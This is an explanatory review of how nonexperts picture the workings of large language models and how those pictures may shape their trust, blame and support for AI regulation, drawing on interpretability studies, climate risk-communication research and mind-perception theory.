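# How lay beliefs about the workings of AI shape public judgments of its risk

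## How neural networks work and how nonexperts picture them

Lay beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are the ideas that people without technical training hold about what AI systems are and how they work. Psychologists, communication scholars and researchers in human–computer interaction study these beliefs because most people who use a chatbot, or vote on how governments should regulate one, never learn what happens inside it. These people still decide how far to trust it, whom to blame when it causes harm, and which safety policies to support, from testing requirements to slowdowns and bans. Researchers ask whether people with different ideas of how AI works also judge its risks differently, and whether those ideas cause the difference.

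A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, some people picture a thermostat dial as a tap that lets in more heat the further it turns, so they set it to maximum to warm a cold room faster. Others don't, because they picture a switch that cuts the heating off at a set temperature. Both end up with a warm room, so neither is likely to find out who is right. People can keep a poor mental model of a chatbot for months in the same way.

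A folk theory is a mental model that many nonexperts share, often without having put it into words or learned it from experts. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a kind of explanation regardless of who gives it, so a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, uses the related phrase "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use and how they might behave.

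Lay beliefs about AI are of two kinds, which studies often mix. Some are about mechanism, or how the system learns and answers, and others are about mind, or whether it wants, knows or feels. Judging the accuracy of either kind requires some knowledge of how the system works.

### How a network learns from text

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from many numerical weights set by training, not from rules written by hand. A large language model (LLM), the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. When training begins, its weights produce gibberish.

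In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a text an enormous number of times. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" as an example. Early in training, the network's guesses are close to random. Later, it assigns most of the probability to "right", "around" and "back".

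Each guess gets a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "Austin is the capital of Texas" and, after "capital of", the network gives "Texas" a probability of 5%. The penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The training program then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would shrink the penalty, and shifts the weight slightly that way. Once the probability for "Texas" has risen to 60%, the penalty is about 0.5. No step in this procedure stores a copy of the sentence. The network must also use the same weights to predict every other sentence in the data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the size of the company's datasets in the trillions of tokens. The weights end up holding mostly regularities that help predict many texts.

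A network that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they use specially formatted examples in which a request is followed by a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Reasoning models go through another round of training that teaches them to write a long string of intermediate tokens before the answer, which improves their results on logic and mathematics. All these stages change the same weights that pretraining set. The weights are then fixed, so a conversation with the finished chatbot does not change them, although the company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

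### One prompt from start to finish

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced it through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes it with "Austin". It gets there like this:

1. In a chatbot, the surrounding product first assembles the input. It joins the user's words to the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents it has fetched.
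2. Software cuts the input into tokens and replaces each with an identification number.
3. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that training has shaped to carry the token's possible meanings. The vector for "bat" starts out with traces of both the animal and the sport.
4. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so that "baseball" earlier in a sentence can strip the animal out of "bat". Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In the Dallas prompt, this is where the network combines "Dallas", "state" and "capital".
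5. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula named softmax converts the scores to probabilities: each token's share is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that developers choose. With invented scores of 5 for "Austin", 2 for "Dallas" and 1 for "Houston", and no other candidates, a temperature of 1 gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A temperature of 2 gives 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%.
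6. The program picks a token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds the token to the input and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end.

Random draws are the reason why the same question can bring different answers on different days.

For a long time little was known about step 4, and much of it is still not understood. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the network, made of "features", which are patterns of activity that each correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. In the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these together with the "capital" features made "Austin" a more likely output. To test this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found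 with a prompt about Oakland, and the model put out "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, but the trace also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes.

### Five lay pictures

Research repeatedly finds five pictures of how AI works among nonexperts, who do not start from this technical account. One person can hold several of these pictures at once. Surveys can measure how many people hold each one, and comparing it with how neural networks actually work shows how accurate it is.

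The database belief is that a chatbot finds and returns a stored answer. People who hold it should expect the same question to bring the same answer, and a missing entry to bring a blank. But a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and when it lacks the facts it may produce a fluent invention, which researchers call a hallucination. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the cause. In Claude, declining to answer is the default, and a feature for familiar names switches that default off. This works well for Michael Jordan, but when the researchers forced the feature on for an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model asserted that he plays chess, a claim it had not retrieved from any stored entry.

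Yet the database belief is partly true of the products, because chatbots now search the web, and fetching a page and citing it is a lookup. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reported that OpenAI runs two separate programs to collect web pages, GPTBot for training its models and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search function. Only the second supports anything like a lookup. Lin cites a test in which adding search results raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 33% to 49% on questions about current facts. A researcher who asks people only whether ChatGPT "looks up" its answers therefore cannot distinguish those who misunderstand the network from those who have used the search function.

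Lin notes that even the network alone can reproduce snippets of its training text word for word, particularly boilerplate and famous passages. Most output recombines material from the training data. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of that data, which is right about the format, since the weights contain no list of sentences.

The programmed-rules belief is that programmers wrote the rules or replies an AI system follows. This was true of older chatbots but is mostly false of today's. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. Claude developed both routes during training without anyone writing them, and the company's own staff had to search for them.

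The belief in programmed rules is partly right, because people make many choices around the network. They select the data, write the standing instructions, and may add filters that are hand-written rules. In the app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Lin recounts, such filters run on the server and interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But some of the model's censorship is in its weights, and outside groups who wanted to remove it could not simply delete a line of code. They had to retrain the model or edit its weights. People who believe in programmed rules are likely to overestimate how exactly a company can specify what its model will do.

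The associative-memory belief, that a cue in the question calls up stored items linked to it, is the hardest of the five to mark as wrong, because associative memory is also an established technical idea. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. When the network is given a damaged or partial pattern, its units adjust one another until they settle into the nearest complete one. Later researchers showed that the attention step in modern LLMs is mathematically equivalent to the update rule of a newer kind of Hopfield network. Mor Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, in which a "key" responds to a pattern in the input and the matching "value" makes certain next tokens likelier. In the Dallas trace, the cue "Dallas" also calls up a linked item, "Texas".

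Many of a neural network's neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a given fact is spread across weights that also serve other facts. The lay picture wrongly puts each fact in its own slot. Networks can also compute answers as well as recall them. Anthropic's researchers considered whether Claude might simply have memorized a huge addition table, but found that it computes sums by two routes.

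The human-like-mind belief, that the system understands, intends or feels roughly as a person does, concerns the system's mind rather than its mechanism. Researchers often study it as mind perception, which is how much agency (planning, choosing) and experience (feeling) people see in an entity, or as anthropomorphism, which is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. In-Mind describes this as a coping strategy in which people faced with an opaque system that speaks their language use the most familiar comparison they have.

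Nonexperts are more wrong about some parts of this belief than others, and they have a point about abilities. Keller and Eisenmann review tests of "theory of mind", the ability to track what others believe. In one, a research assistant wrote forty new false-belief stories so that the models could not have memorized them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In another, small changes to a classic story, such as making an opaque bag transparent, caused the older GPT-3.5 to make errors no adult would make. A later analysis traced many of these errors to gaps in knowledge of the physical world (what it means for a bag to be transparent) and found that stating this explicitly removed many of them.

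Lin thinks the models have functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness. Keller and Eisenmann treat understanding as a matter of degree and think it is premature to dismiss the possibility that the models have it. Because experts disagree, researchers who score "AI understands what I say" as an error on a questionnaire are taking a side. Conversation is also a poor guide to how the system works. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying the 1, as taught in school, but it actually used a different method to get 95.

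### Is "it only predicts the next word" the right answer?

The fifth picture, the word-prediction belief, is that the system builds its answer by predicting likely next words from learned patterns. Explainers usually teach this picture. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reprints the script of a video for laypeople that gives the standard version, in which the model predicts a word, adds it to the input and repeats. This correctly describes steps 5 and 6 above. It also helps people expect the right sort of mistake, because a system built to produce likely text will sometimes produce text that is likely but false.

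Saying that a language model "only" predicts the next token is misleading, partly because it describes pretraining and the output step but leaves out the later training and the product around the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. The model still predicted one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results were added to its input.

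A simple training goal does not imply simple processing. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, whose goals of survival and reproduction led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Lindsey and colleagues found more direct evidence in a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise and choose the rhyme at the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They saw such planning in about half of the poems they examined, so it may not be universal, but it shows that a network that produces one word at a time can plan more than one word ahead.

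Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the more philosophical objection that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses levels of description. The essay argues that, at the same level, a human being is a predictor of the next piece of sense data, and nobody concludes from this that people do not think. The comparison relies on a theory of the brain that neuroscientists still debate. The point about levels does not depend on that theory, because a true description of what a system was trained to do does not settle what it can do.

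People use mental models to make predictions, and events have since tested this one. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the real hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all 175,187 files himself without an error, and later did the same with a shortened version of about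 76,000 lines.

The title of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) borrows a 2021 phrase for systems that stitch words together without reference to meaning. He meant it ironically and had to add a note saying so. Anyone who judged these systems' abilities by the description "just a word predictor" would not have expected the apparent proof.

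In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims made for LLMs, objects that AI did not do this alone, because Alpöge guided the work over months. That is a fair warning against the belief that AI has a human-like mind and against reading the proof as the work of an independent agent. It does little to support the belief that LLMs only predict words, since the guidance was worth giving only because the model could do mathematics at that level. Proof is also a favorable case. Lin observes that systems that pair a model with an evaluator do best where a program can check each candidate answer, and less well where the criteria are vague. So although the proof shows that the word-prediction belief can lead people to underrate AI's ability, it does not show that a chatbot's legal or medical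 advice is sound.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin attributes errors of this sort to four confusions between things that the technology keeps separate. In his account, people confuse the training goal with the deployed system, the distribution a model has learned with one sample from it, three kinds of memory with one another, and competence at tasks with agency. The three kinds of memory are the weights, which hold a lossy compression of the training data; the context, which is the text the model is currently working on; and outside storage, such as logs, user profiles and document collections. If a user mentions a birthday, it enters the context at once but does not enter the weights. Whether the chatbot "remembers" it next month depends on whether the product wrote it to storage.

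The table lists the six misconceptions Lin describes and the true part of each. The last column, which is not Lin's, matches each misconception with the closest of the five lay pictures.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it runs together | Nearest lay picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pretraining consists of next-token prediction | Training goal and deployed system | Word-prediction belief |
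| LLMs give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns of a huge body of text | Learned distribution and single sample | Word-prediction belief |
| LLMs just memorize their training data | Some passages do come out word for word | Weights, context and outside storage | Database belief |
| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, but products may add storage | Weights, context and outside storage | Database or associative-memory belief |
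| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters outside them | Programmed-rules belief |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models are competent at many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Human-like-mind belief |

Two of the six mistakes are pairs of opposite beliefs, and Lin treats both beliefs in each pair as errors. A survey respondent who rejects the belief that AI has a human-like mind may therefore still hold an inaccurate one. Lin argues for his taxonomy but collected no data on how many people make each mistake, and Keller and Eisenmann would contest his verdict on the sixth.

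### Terms for reading the studies

Trust is a stated willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaire ratings. Reliance is what people do with the system's output. Someone can say they distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer. In one study described in In-Mind, participants estimated quantities and could use advice from ChatGPT. A common measure for such tasks is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who begins at 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, which shows greater reliance but not necessarily greater trust.

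A correlation means that two things vary together. Its coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If people who believe chatbots work by predicting words trust them less, the belief might be lowering their trust. But distrust might also lead people to favor this dismissive description, or a third factor, such as a job in software, might shape both. An experiment addresses the last two possibilities by assigning people at random to different conditions, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. In a vignette experiment, each condition is a version of a short story that participants read and then judge.

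When participants are randomly assigned to read different stories or descriptions, researchers can conclude that the difference between the texts caused the difference in judgment, but not that it did so by changing beliefs about how AI works. A text that presents a chatbot as a word predictor may also sound colder or more expert than the text it is compared with, so a careful experimenter measures whether participants' beliefs changed.

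Preregistration means that researchers publicly post their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data. This lets readers check whether a team measured ten outcomes and reported only the two that supported its hypotheses, but it doesn't improve badly worded questions.

Studies report effects in different units, and d puts them on one scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. If people rate their trust on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the treated group averages 0.45 points higher than the control group, d is 0.45/1.5 = 0.30. Assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread, about 62% of the treated group score above the control average, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. A randomly chosen treated person scores higher than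 a randomly chosen control person about 58% of the time. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15.

Effects of that size are easy to miss. A study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.30 at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. With 100 per group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.28, nearly as large as the effect.

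## Why a belief about mechanism might change a judgment of risk

The main reason to expect that people's ideas of how AI works affect their judgments of its risk comes from research on other hazards. In the early 1990s the engineer Granger Morgan, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models approach to risk communication. Their book *Risk Communication* starts from the problem that people have to make decisions about radon, vaccines or nuclear power with little time to study them, so experts must choose which few facts to tell them. The right choice depends on what people already believe.

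Researchers who use this approach first diagram the experts' account of a hazard, showing its causes, its effects and the points where someone could intervene. They then interview members of the public, starting with open questions because a question that names a cause can suggest it to the person answering. Next they run a larger survey to count how many people hold each belief. Finally, they write a message that fills the gaps most relevant to people's decisions and test it on readers. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) argue that nobody can know what information people need without talking to them.

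The approach assumes that people infer remedies from what they believe causes a problem. If they do, someone who is wrong about the cause may favor the wrong remedy, however worried they are.

### Blaming the ozone hole

Climate change is the best-studied case. Burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide to the air, which slows the escape of heat from the Earth. The ozone hole is a separate problem, in which chemicals once common in spray cans thin a high layer of gas that blocks ultraviolet light. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, found that their interviewees tended to confuse the two. Interviewees often named spray cans and pollution in general as main causes of warming. They mostly proposed general pollution control and rarely linked their remedies to carbon dioxide or energy use.

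In a 2010 Yale survey, 69% of respondents thought banning aerosol spray cans would reduce global warming, and 67% thought reducing toxic waste would (CleanTechnica, *Americans Have Some Strange Ideas About What Causes Global Warming*, 2010). About 43% thought it would help to stop rockets from punching holes in the ozone layer (Grist, 2010). The Yale researchers concluded that mistakes about causes led many people to the wrong solutions (summary in Resilience, *Americans’ knowledge of climate change*, 2010). But they asked about causes and solutions in the same survey, so they could not tell which belief came first.

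Estimates of how many people hold the ozone belief depend on how researchers ask. In *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) gave a 1992 questionnaire to a similar group of educated laypeople in 2009, who rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 people in San Diego, most of them visitors to parks. When these people explained global warming in their own words, 16% blamed damage to the atmosphere, such as ozone loss, but 74% blamed ozone depletion when the questionnaire covered possible causes one by one. Researchers who offer people ready-made descriptions of a chatbot could similarly inflate the share who appear to believe them.

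A wrong belief about the cause of climate change can go with more support for the right policy. Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, interviewed 77 Americans and surveyed samples of 1,013 and 1,820 people. In the larger survey, people who blamed smog, spray cans, toxic waste or the ozone hole were more likely to support cutting carbon emissions, even after the researchers adjusted for ideology, party and other climate knowledge. People who held these beliefs to an average degree were 25% more likely to support the cuts than people who did not hold them at all. People who believed that natural variability is a major cause of recent warming were 7% less likely to support them.

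Pollution and natural cycles are both mistaken explanations of global warming, but only someone who blames pollution thinks that people cause the warming and could stop it. When an interviewer asked a 60-year-old man who believed in natural cycles what could be done, he answered, "Actually, nothing." If the same holds for AI, the accuracy of a belief may matter less than whether it implies that a person made the system behave as it does and can correct it.

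Fleming and colleagues warn that their data cannot show causation. General worry about the environment, which they did not adjust for, could explain part of the pattern, since believing that toxic waste warms the planet gives no reason to cut carbon.

### What happened when researchers taught the mechanism

Ranney and Clark tried to change people's beliefs about the mechanism of global warming. In their 35-word explanation, the Earth turns visible sunlight into infrared light, greenhouse gases absorb the infrared, and so the energy leaves more slowly and the planet warms. Nobody in their San Diego survey explained this correctly, but people who knew more of the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept that warming is happening (r = 0.22).

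Ranney and Clark then gave people a 400-word version. In an experiment with 80 Berkeley students, average acceptance of global warming on a scale from 1 to 9 rose from 6.20 before reading to 6.54 afterwards, and was 6.44 about four days later. The initial rise of 0.34 was 12% of the 2.80 points left on the scale. Over five experiments, the median gain in acceptance was 14% of the possible gain right after the lesson and 9% after delays of 4 to 34 days. The median gain in knowledge was 41% of the possible gain.

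These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear. Most samples were small groups of students. The researchers mainly compared participants' answers before and after reading, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Ranney and Clark checked for this by giving some students only the questionnaire after the reading and found no problem, but a comparison group that read an unrelated text would have been a stronger test.

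They also report that conservatives moved as much as liberals. In one experiment the correlation between conservatism and the gain was −0.03, but with 38 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.29, so the two sides could still differ moderately.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism caused the change. Ranney and Clark think a mechanism is especially good at breaking ties, because people who deny global warming have no rival mechanism to offer. But when they gave another group seven striking statistics and no mechanism, acceptance rose by 15% of the possible gain, about as much as with the mechanism. Misleading statistics lowered acceptance by 11% of the possible drop. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that short pieces of information can change attitudes than to the claim that explaining a mechanism is the best way to change them.

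Accepting that a problem exists is also different from supporting a policy. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for climate policies depended on respondents' beliefs about whether the policies would cut emissions, how they would affect poor households, and what they would cost the respondents themselves. Educational videos that explained how the policies work raised support, while videos that only showed the impacts of climate change did not. Explaining how a neural network learns may likewise raise support for a law on safety testing less than explaining how testing would catch a dangerous model.

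### Mind perception and blame

The climate studies cover only beliefs about mechanism, since nobody thinks carbon dioxide has intentions. A theory of AI risk perception also has to cover beliefs about mind, because many people think chatbots do have intentions.

The standard account comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). *Dimensions of Mind Perception* used 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, an adult man, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. The mental abilities formed two groups, with those in each group rising and falling together across the characters. Experience covered 11 abilities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency covered seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought. People gave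 God much agency and little experience.

The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. How much punishment people thought a character deserved for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with its experience (r = 0.22). How painful they would find it to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with its agency (r = 0.26).

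For AI, the theory predicts that people who think a chatbot plans and chooses will blame it when it causes harm, and that people who think it feels will hesitate to delete it. The theory does not settle whether people who blame the AI will blame the company that built it any less. They may blame both, as they blame an employee and the manager who failed to supervise him. The 2007 correlations cover 13 characters, only one of which was a machine, so they give little information about differences between AI systems.

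### Theory of machine and trust

Mind perception explains less about why people would take a machine's advice. The organizational researcher Jennifer Logg developed "theory of machine," modeled on theory of mind, to study this. Her interview for McDonough School of Business' *Office Hours* describes it as the study of how people expect human and algorithmic judgment to differ in the information that goes in, how the judge uses it, and what comes out. Someone may expect a doctor to notice that a patient looks frightened (input), a program to weigh every symptom the same way each time (process), and the program's advice to be more consistent but less personal (output).

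Expecting a machine to calculate could make people trust it more or less, depending on the task. When Logg's participants defined an algorithm, 42% said it was mathematics, an equation or a calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% logic or a formula. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *In-Mind* describes older work in which people avoided an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake. Both reactions make sense for someone who expects calculation, because a calculator should be exact and one wrong sum suggests that it is broken.

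Theory of machine does not separate beliefs about mechanism from beliefs about mind. For example, *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two studies in which participants consistently judged AI to decide by reason and humans by emotion. "It decides by reason" could mean that the system runs a formula or that it has a cool, rational mind, and these beliefs would predict different judgments of blame. The theory also began as a comparison between people and machines. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending it to the differences people see between AI systems, which is closer to what is needed here because the five lay pictures are all of machines.

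### What each belief should predict

We can use these theories to work out what each of the five beliefs should imply by asking how someone who held it would interpret a harmful answer.

Someone who believes that AI follows rules written by programmers would see a harmful answer as a bug that the programmers introduced and can find and fix. This person would probably blame the programmers and worry little about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. They have reason to support liability for companies, but little reason to support a slowdown in AI development. Their trust in the system would probably depend on their trust in the company.

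People who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database would probably attribute its errors to wrong, missing or outdated entries. They would probably trust it on facts, assuming that somebody had checked the entries, and blame whoever supplied a bad one. They would probably also find the idea of losing control of AI far-fetched, because a database has no aims.

The belief that AI works like an associative memory gives the weakest predictions. It explains mix-ups, since a cue can call up the wrong item, but it doesn't specify who stored the items or whether anyone can correct them.

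People can draw opposite conclusions from the belief that an AI system works by predicting words. People who emphasize that it only predicts words would likely distrust its facts and see little danger in it. Others, who emphasize that it learned its patterns, may notice that nobody wrote its replies or can promise what it will produce, which is a reason to test it before release. A survey question that doesn't distinguish these two interpretations could show no average effect even if both groups base their judgments on the belief.

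To people who believe AI has a human-like mind, a harmful answer looks like a choice. Believing that the AI has agency should make them more likely to blame it and make loss of control easier to imagine. Believing that it has experiences should make it seem a better confidant and might make them want to protect it. The effect on their policy views is uncertain, because people who think they face a rival mind may want to stop it or may conclude that nobody can.

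The table gives these predictions in brief. All of them are hypotheses, not findings.

| Belief | Harm looks like | Hypothesis: trust | Hypothesis: blame | Hypothesis: policy and worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A bad or missing entry | High for facts | Whoever supplied the data | Rules on accuracy and privacy; little worry about control |
| Programmed-rules | A bug | Depends on trust in the company | Programmers and their employer | Liability and required fixes; little worry about control |
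| Associative-memory | A mix-up | Moderate | Whoever chose the training data, if anyone | Rules on training data; no clear prediction on control |
| Word-prediction | A plausible mistake | Low for facts | The company that deployed it, or the user who did not check | Warnings and limits on use; testing, if people see that nobody wrote the replies |
| Human-like-mind | A choice | High for personal advice | The AI itself, perhaps alongside the company | Slowdowns and bans, or fatalism |

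### Two campaigns with different explanations

Advocates already act on theories of this kind, and they disagree. Some AI safety advocates think the most important fact the public is missing is that developers cannot fully explain how their own models work. In their view, people treat AI as ordinary software and so assume that somebody wrote its behavior and understands it. They expect that people who learned otherwise would worry more and support stricter rules. The advocates are right that developers cannot fully explain their models, since even Anthropic's researchers could explain only some of the answers they traced.

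Critics of this argument doubt that most people have such a detailed picture. They say many computer users think of software as a magic box that sometimes breaks, with no idea of code or its authors. If so, telling these people that "nobody wrote the rules" corrects a belief they never held. The advocates' message should then have the most effect on people who already believed that AI follows programmed rules, and little effect on people who had no picture of how it works.

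The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to explain social issues, recommends that they begin by explaining AI in plain terms, as a computer process that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or support decisions. Its toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), argues that people struggle to see regulation as necessary and legitimate unless they understand that AI is a human-made system. It also advises campaigners to point out who chooses a system's goals, data and uses, and to avoid describing AI as an unstoppable force. The institute believes that people who think AI is intelligent in a human sense are more likely to treat its outputs as unquestionable, accept harm as inevitable and assume that nobody can govern it. The toolkit, which is separate from the institute's experiments, gives no figures for these effects.

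The two campaigns may both be right, but about different policies. Someone who sees human choices behind every AI system has a reason to support audits, liability and rules against discrimination, while someone who learns that builders do not understand the systems they build has a reason to support testing before release or a slowdown. Researchers who ask only whether people favor "more regulation" would miss this difference.

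### The rival view: values and trust come first

Many researchers think that beliefs about how a technology works have little effect on people's attitudes to it. On their view, people's attitudes come mainly from their values, their politics and their trust in institutions, and people adopt an explanation of the technology afterwards to justify what they already feel. Dislike of technology companies, for example, would lead people to call a chatbot "just autocomplete".

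Climate research strongly supports this view. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 nations, and found that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief in climate change far better than education or how much people thought they knew. In the surveys by Fleming and colleagues, liberals were more likely to mistakenly blame pollution and the ozone hole, and conservatives were more likely to mistakenly blame natural variability, as one would expect if people chose the causes that suited their politics. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whom Ranney and Clark quote as an opponent, concluded that teaching science to the public cannot be expected to end the conflict over climate change. Ranney and Clark reply that culture and knowledge interact, and that general science literacy, which Kahan measured, is a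 poor measure of whether someone knows the mechanism.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers studying for a master's degree in computer science, and reported that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and skepticism about technology were important drivers of attitudes to AI. The method can't establish that these factors cause the attitudes, because the researchers fitted a causal model to survey answers and did not change anyone's values. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that people on the left tend to favor government oversight, while people on the right are more supportive of industry self-regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that political identity affects which institutions people regard as legitimate, and so how they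 receive information about AI.

Politics may have less effect on how much people worry about AI than on who they think should control it. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but the two groups differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. On climate change, by contrast, the parties also differ in how concerned they are. If party does not already determine how worried people are about AI, their beliefs about how it works could have more influence on that worry.

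The rival view and the mental-models approach can both be partly true, since values might determine how much people worry while beliefs about how AI works shape which remedy they favor. The two predict different results in surveys and experiments. The rival view predicts that in a survey, the link between a belief about mechanism and an attitude will mostly disappear once researchers adjust for values and trust. In an experiment, it predicts that a text explaining how AI works will change what people believe about the mechanism but have little effect on their trust, blame or policy views.

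## Interviews and focus groups: the pictures in people's own words

To test whether beliefs about how AI works change judgments of its risk, researchers first need to know which beliefs people hold. Questionnaires can suggest answers to respondents, so interviewers ask people to explain AI in their own words. Some also ask them to think aloud while using a chatbot or to draw what happens to a message after they send it. The researchers then label passages in the transcripts and group the labels into themes.

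Interviews are good at showing what a belief contains and how people reason from it, but they can't show how common it is because the samples are small and not random. For *Chatbots for News* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in October 2025, 27 in the United States and 26 in India. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, such interviews bring out the range of people's experiences, not their frequency, and a theme generally had to come up with at least three interviewees in one country to be included in the report. CNTI still writes that "well over half" of the interviewees had received wrong information from a chatbot, but that proportion describes only these 53 people. The interviews in *Digital Companionship* (2025), with 15 users of ChatGPT and 15 of the companion chatbot Replika, also aimed for detailed accounts of experience rather than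 claims about a population.

Interviews cannot establish causes either. Someone who says she distrusts a chatbot because it sells her data may have distrusted it before she came to believe that. Most recent studies also leave out people who don't use chatbots. CNTI excluded anyone who used one less than once a week, although people who never use chatbots also have views on how governments should regulate them.

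### A machine that looks things up

The belief that AI is a database comes up repeatedly in these studies, often mixed with the idea of a search engine. The best evidence comes from a study that did not ask about this belief, so no question could have suggested it. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee physics teachers worked through tasks on material written by ChatGPT, and some of them mentioned how they thought it worked. The most common idea was a database, and one of them said, "It's just a database".

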